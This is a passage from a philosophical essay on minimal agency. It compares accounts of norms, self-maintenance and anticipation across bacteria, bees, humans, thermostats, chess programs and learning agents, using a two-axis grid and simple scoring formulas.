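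Tyler Burge, in a 2009 article and a 2010 book, also extends agency to single-celled organisms, without requiring them to represent anything. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes Burge's description of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". The behaviour must come from the organism's "central behavioral capacities". A swimming paramecium qualifies, but a reflex arc does not because we attribute it to a part of the animal. Sneezing and shivering are behaviour of the whole animal, but Burge does not count them as action.

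Sneezing and shivering also have functions, so function alone can't distinguish action from other behaviour on Burge's account. The distinction has to rest on the central capacities, and Pollon objects that Burge never explains what these are in a creature without a nervous system. Pollon argues that the most natural biological readings of Burge's description let all behaviour count as action. His own proposal starts from organisms such as the water flea *Daphnia*, which moves toward the best overall place for its competing needs. A flea that has found plenty of one thing it needs can therefore still be in the wrong place.

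Winning looks for norms in mechanisms inside the system that monitor its performance and censure failures. Such mechanisms already exist inside cells. The correction of DNA copying errors seems to be a good example, since the cell's own machinery detects and removes misplaced building blocks. Agency also requires control based on preferences between possible states of affairs.

These accounts can give different results for the same system. A projective simulation (PS) agent with reflection rejects a move that earned no reward last time, so it monitors and censures its own candidate actions in a simple way. This comes close to what Winning requires for a norm, but the agent does nothing to maintain its own existence. A bacterium with no mechanism for detecting its own errors would maintain itself without meeting Winning's requirement.

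### Whether the weakest norm allows for error

Barzegar and colleagues require only that stored information guide a system's later interactions. This norm distinguishes agents from other things, but it doesn't distinguish an agent's successes from its failures. A spam filter that puts a genuine email in the junk folder still meets the norm, because it uses its stored information just as it does when it sorts correctly. A system that never used its stored information would violate the norm, but by their definition it would not be an agent.

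The account of what makes something a model of its surroundings comes closer to a norm that allows for error. Similarity is not enough, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. On this account, a model represents the environment to the extent that it *helps* the agent in later interactions. A model can fail to help, so this would make error possible. But a model can help only with something the agent needs or is trying to do, and the definition does not specify what that is.

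Prediction makes possible a kind of error that doesn't depend on anyone's goal, because a system's next input can differ from the one it predicted. Horibe and Suzuki treat the gap between the state a system anticipates and the state that follows as the signal that drives its corrections. A mismatch isn't enough unless the system uses it to correct itself. An old newspaper may contain a wrong weather forecast but doesn't correct it, whereas a Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS) agent uses the mismatch to adjust its model. So the weak norm can allow for error once a system predicts and corrects itself, but not at the lowest level, where a system only sorts its inputs.

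Barzegar and colleagues also suggest applying their definition only to systems that meet the one in *Defining Agency*. All their agents would then be self-maintaining, which would rule out the spam filter and the electron. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that their norm is the less demanding one.

### Actions that harm the agent

When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, the stinger usually stays in the skin and the bee dies, so stinging cannot count as success by the standard of the bee's own survival. It can count as success by the standard of natural selection, because it protects a nest full of the bee's relatives. It can also count as successful self-maintenance if the system is the colony rather than the bee, which is another reason to settle the system's boundary first.

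People also risk their lives by smoking, going on hunger strike and running into burning houses. A defender of self-maintenance as the standard can argue that all such behaviour helps some self-maintaining system to continue, or accept that some purposes have nothing to do with continued existence. Barandiaran and colleagues take the first option by counting many kinds of process as self-maintaining, including patterns of brain activity and social habits. Each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next, so smoking meets the habit's norm even though it violates the body's.

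This covers the cases but makes the condition easier to meet. If a habit can have a norm of its own, perhaps any activity that keeps itself going can. A Parkinson's tremor might then have its own norm, because a loop of brain activity may sustain it. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the hand's shaking doesn't help maintain that loop. This reply preserves their verdict on the tremor, but it makes the norm depend on details of the brain that nobody checks before calling a movement an action.

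Winning's approach fits the smoker better. If she prefers to stop and reproaches herself for each cigarette, she fails by a standard that operates inside her, whether or not that standard helps her survive. The approach does not help with the bee unless something in the bee registers the sting as a success or a failure.

### Making an outside standard one's own

If the experimenters rewarded the PS agent in the invasion game for letting the attacker through, it would learn to do that, and no part of it would detect a failure.

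One way to find out whether a standard has become a system's own is to remove its outside source. Suppose the defender's weight for the correct move is 11 and its weight for the wrong move is 1, so it succeeds with probability 11/12, or about 92%. The experimenters now stop giving rewards. With a forgetting rate of 1/50, the part of each weight above 1 shrinks by 2% per cycle. After *n* cycles, the chance of the correct move is

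$$p_n = \frac{1 + 10 \times 0.98^n}{2 + 10 \times 0.98^n}$$

This is about 70% after 100 cycles and 54% after 200. The defender gradually goes back to guessing, even though it still has an attacker to block. An agent that never forgets would keep its old habit, but it could not tell a later success from a later failure.

A FEPS agent does better on this test. Researchers choose its target, but the agent retains the preference for that target and can keep pursuing it after they leave. It also detects its own failed predictions without any reward. It still cannot question the target, so it pursues whichever one the researchers mark.

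Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from outside. A person takes over social norms, acts on them, and succeeds or fails, and the result affects the person's social identity. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly accepts that reinforcement learning captures an important part of normativity, because evaluation is part of the agent's interaction and learning, but denies that large language models have their own standards of success or can evaluate their outputs without external signals. The claim about evaluation is too strong, since a language model can reread its own proof and find a mistake. But people supplied the standard for a valid proof, so language models may still lack standards of their own.

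*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* argues that any agency machines appear to have reflects the people who made them. This can't be the whole difference between a machine and an organism, because a bacterium also inherited its mechanisms. The paper's emphasis on precariousness is more convincing, because a cell that fails to find food falls apart, while a chess program that loses is unharmed.

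Engineers might be able to give a program a similar stake. *OpenLife* (2026), a project on artificial life with agents built on language models, defines lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. Suppose a program has to earn the fees for its servers and stops running when the money is gone. Its earning and its running then depend on each other. Barandiaran and colleagues define a self-sustaining network as one in which each process depends on another and enables another, so these two processes might qualify. Someone who requires a system to rebuild its own parts, as a cell does, would not count them.

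Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and considers whether they apply to groups and to people combined with machines. In such a case, the program might contribute to a larger system's standard without having one of its own.

### Norms and simulation on a grid

The grid classifies systems by two properties that vary independently. One is whether a system's own continued existence provides a standard of success for what it does, and the other is how far the system simulates possible futures before acting.

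| | No simulation | Partial or unproven simulation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard from outside** | Thermostat | | Chess program that searches ahead |
| **Standard from its own existence** | Bacterium | Rat | Human |

The chess program compares many possible futures by a standard that its programmers gave it. The bacterium doesn't compare futures, but its standard of success is its own because it can starve. A FEPS agent would fit in the table's empty cell, since it plans with a learned model but doesn't simulate possible futures.

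The grid doesn't show the differences within the lower row. A human can adopt standards that have little to do with survival, and can decide in the middle of a game to lose to a child on purpose. Winning's distinction between acting on inclination and acting on commitment would divide the row further. But the grid is enough to show what happens when we try to put all five systems on one line.

Suppose we score the standard 0 if it comes from outside and 1 if it comes from the system's own existence, and score simulation 0, ½ or 1. Any single ranking then needs a weight *w* for norms:

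$$\text{score} = w \times \text{norm} + (1-w) \times \text{simulation}$$

The thermostat always comes last and the human first, but the order in between depends on *w*.

| Weight on norms | Bacterium | Rat | Chess program | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Chess program, rat, bacterium |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Rat, chess program, bacterium |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Rat, bacterium, chess program |

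No fact about these systems determines which weight to use. Without a weight, we can rank one system above another only if it scores at least as high on both properties and higher on at least one. By this rule, the human ranks above the rat, the rat above the bacterium, and the bacterium above the thermostat. The chess program ranks above the thermostat and below the human, but it can't be ranked against the bacterium or the rat.

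A single scale can still cover everything from reflex to simulation if it measures only what happens between input and action. The grader should then record separately where the standard of success comes from, as with learning.

### Proposals that tie anticipation to self-maintenance

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) rejects this separation. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to regenerate the structures that keep it going. Goal-directedness adds a bias toward states in which the system can survive. Agency begins when the system also produces its own anticipations of future events, which change how it interacts with its surroundings before those events occur. A thermostat does not qualify because its sensors, actions and criteria of success all come from outside.

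Their proposal is closer to the grid than this definition suggests. They arrange the conditions in a partial order instead of a ladder, and treat machines with externally assigned goals as side cases. They also propose separate measures, including the Semantic Closure Index. To calculate it, each structure that links a system's sensing to its actions is weighted by how much survival depends on it. The index is the share of the total weight held by structures that the system maintains itself and that demonstrably work. If three structures have weights of 3, 1 and 1 and only the first qualifies, the index is 3/5.

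For anticipation, they measure how much an investigator's prediction of the system's action improves when the investigator adds internal variables *I* that represent possible futures:

$$\text{AMI} = \mathcal{L}(\text{action} \mid \text{other data}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{action} \mid \text{other data}, I)$$

Here 𝓛 is the prediction error, and the other data include present inputs and the system's history. This measure can fail to detect simulation. If a chess program always makes the same move in a given position, its move can be predicted perfectly from the position alone, and the internal variables don't improve the prediction. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider it stronger evidence if disrupting those variables makes the system act less well. A chess program would pass a version of that test that replaced survival with winning, but it would still score zero for maintaining its own structures.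 A system can therefore do well on one of their two measures and badly on the other, as it can on the two sides of the grid.

Horibe and Suzuki place systems on one spectrum, from a rolling stone to a human. They accept that programs with world models use internal simulations, but they rank a bacterium above these programs because engineers chose the programs' objectives. Their ranking therefore gives more weight to where a system's norms come from than to whether it can simulate. This is a defensible use of the word "agency", but it doesn't explain how the programs choose.

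Horibe and Suzuki also credit the bacterium with anticipation, citing *E. coli*'s response to warmth. But the individual cell has no forecast to correct, so the gap between an anticipated and an actual state is, in this case, part of the observer's description. They themselves want to keep such descriptions separate from what the system does.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the stronger claim that prediction is part of what makes behaviour purposive. It draws on the biologist Robert Rosen, who studied organisms as anticipatory systems, and on Mark Bickhard, who based representation on a self-maintaining system's anticipation of further interactions. It also traces the idea to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, but their 1943 classification includes purposeful behaviour without prediction, such as an amoeba following a source.

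Self-maintenance helps explain why anticipation evolved, since a cell that prepares for a shortage is more likely to survive it. But the bacterium can do this through an inherited link, and the chess program can simulate without any need to survive. To show a closer connection, researchers would have to find a self-maintaining system that corrects its own forecasts within its lifetime. They would then have to disrupt those forecasts without otherwise damaging the system and see whether it becomes worse at keeping itself alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose controls for that kind of experiment, but describe their conditions as conceptual so far.
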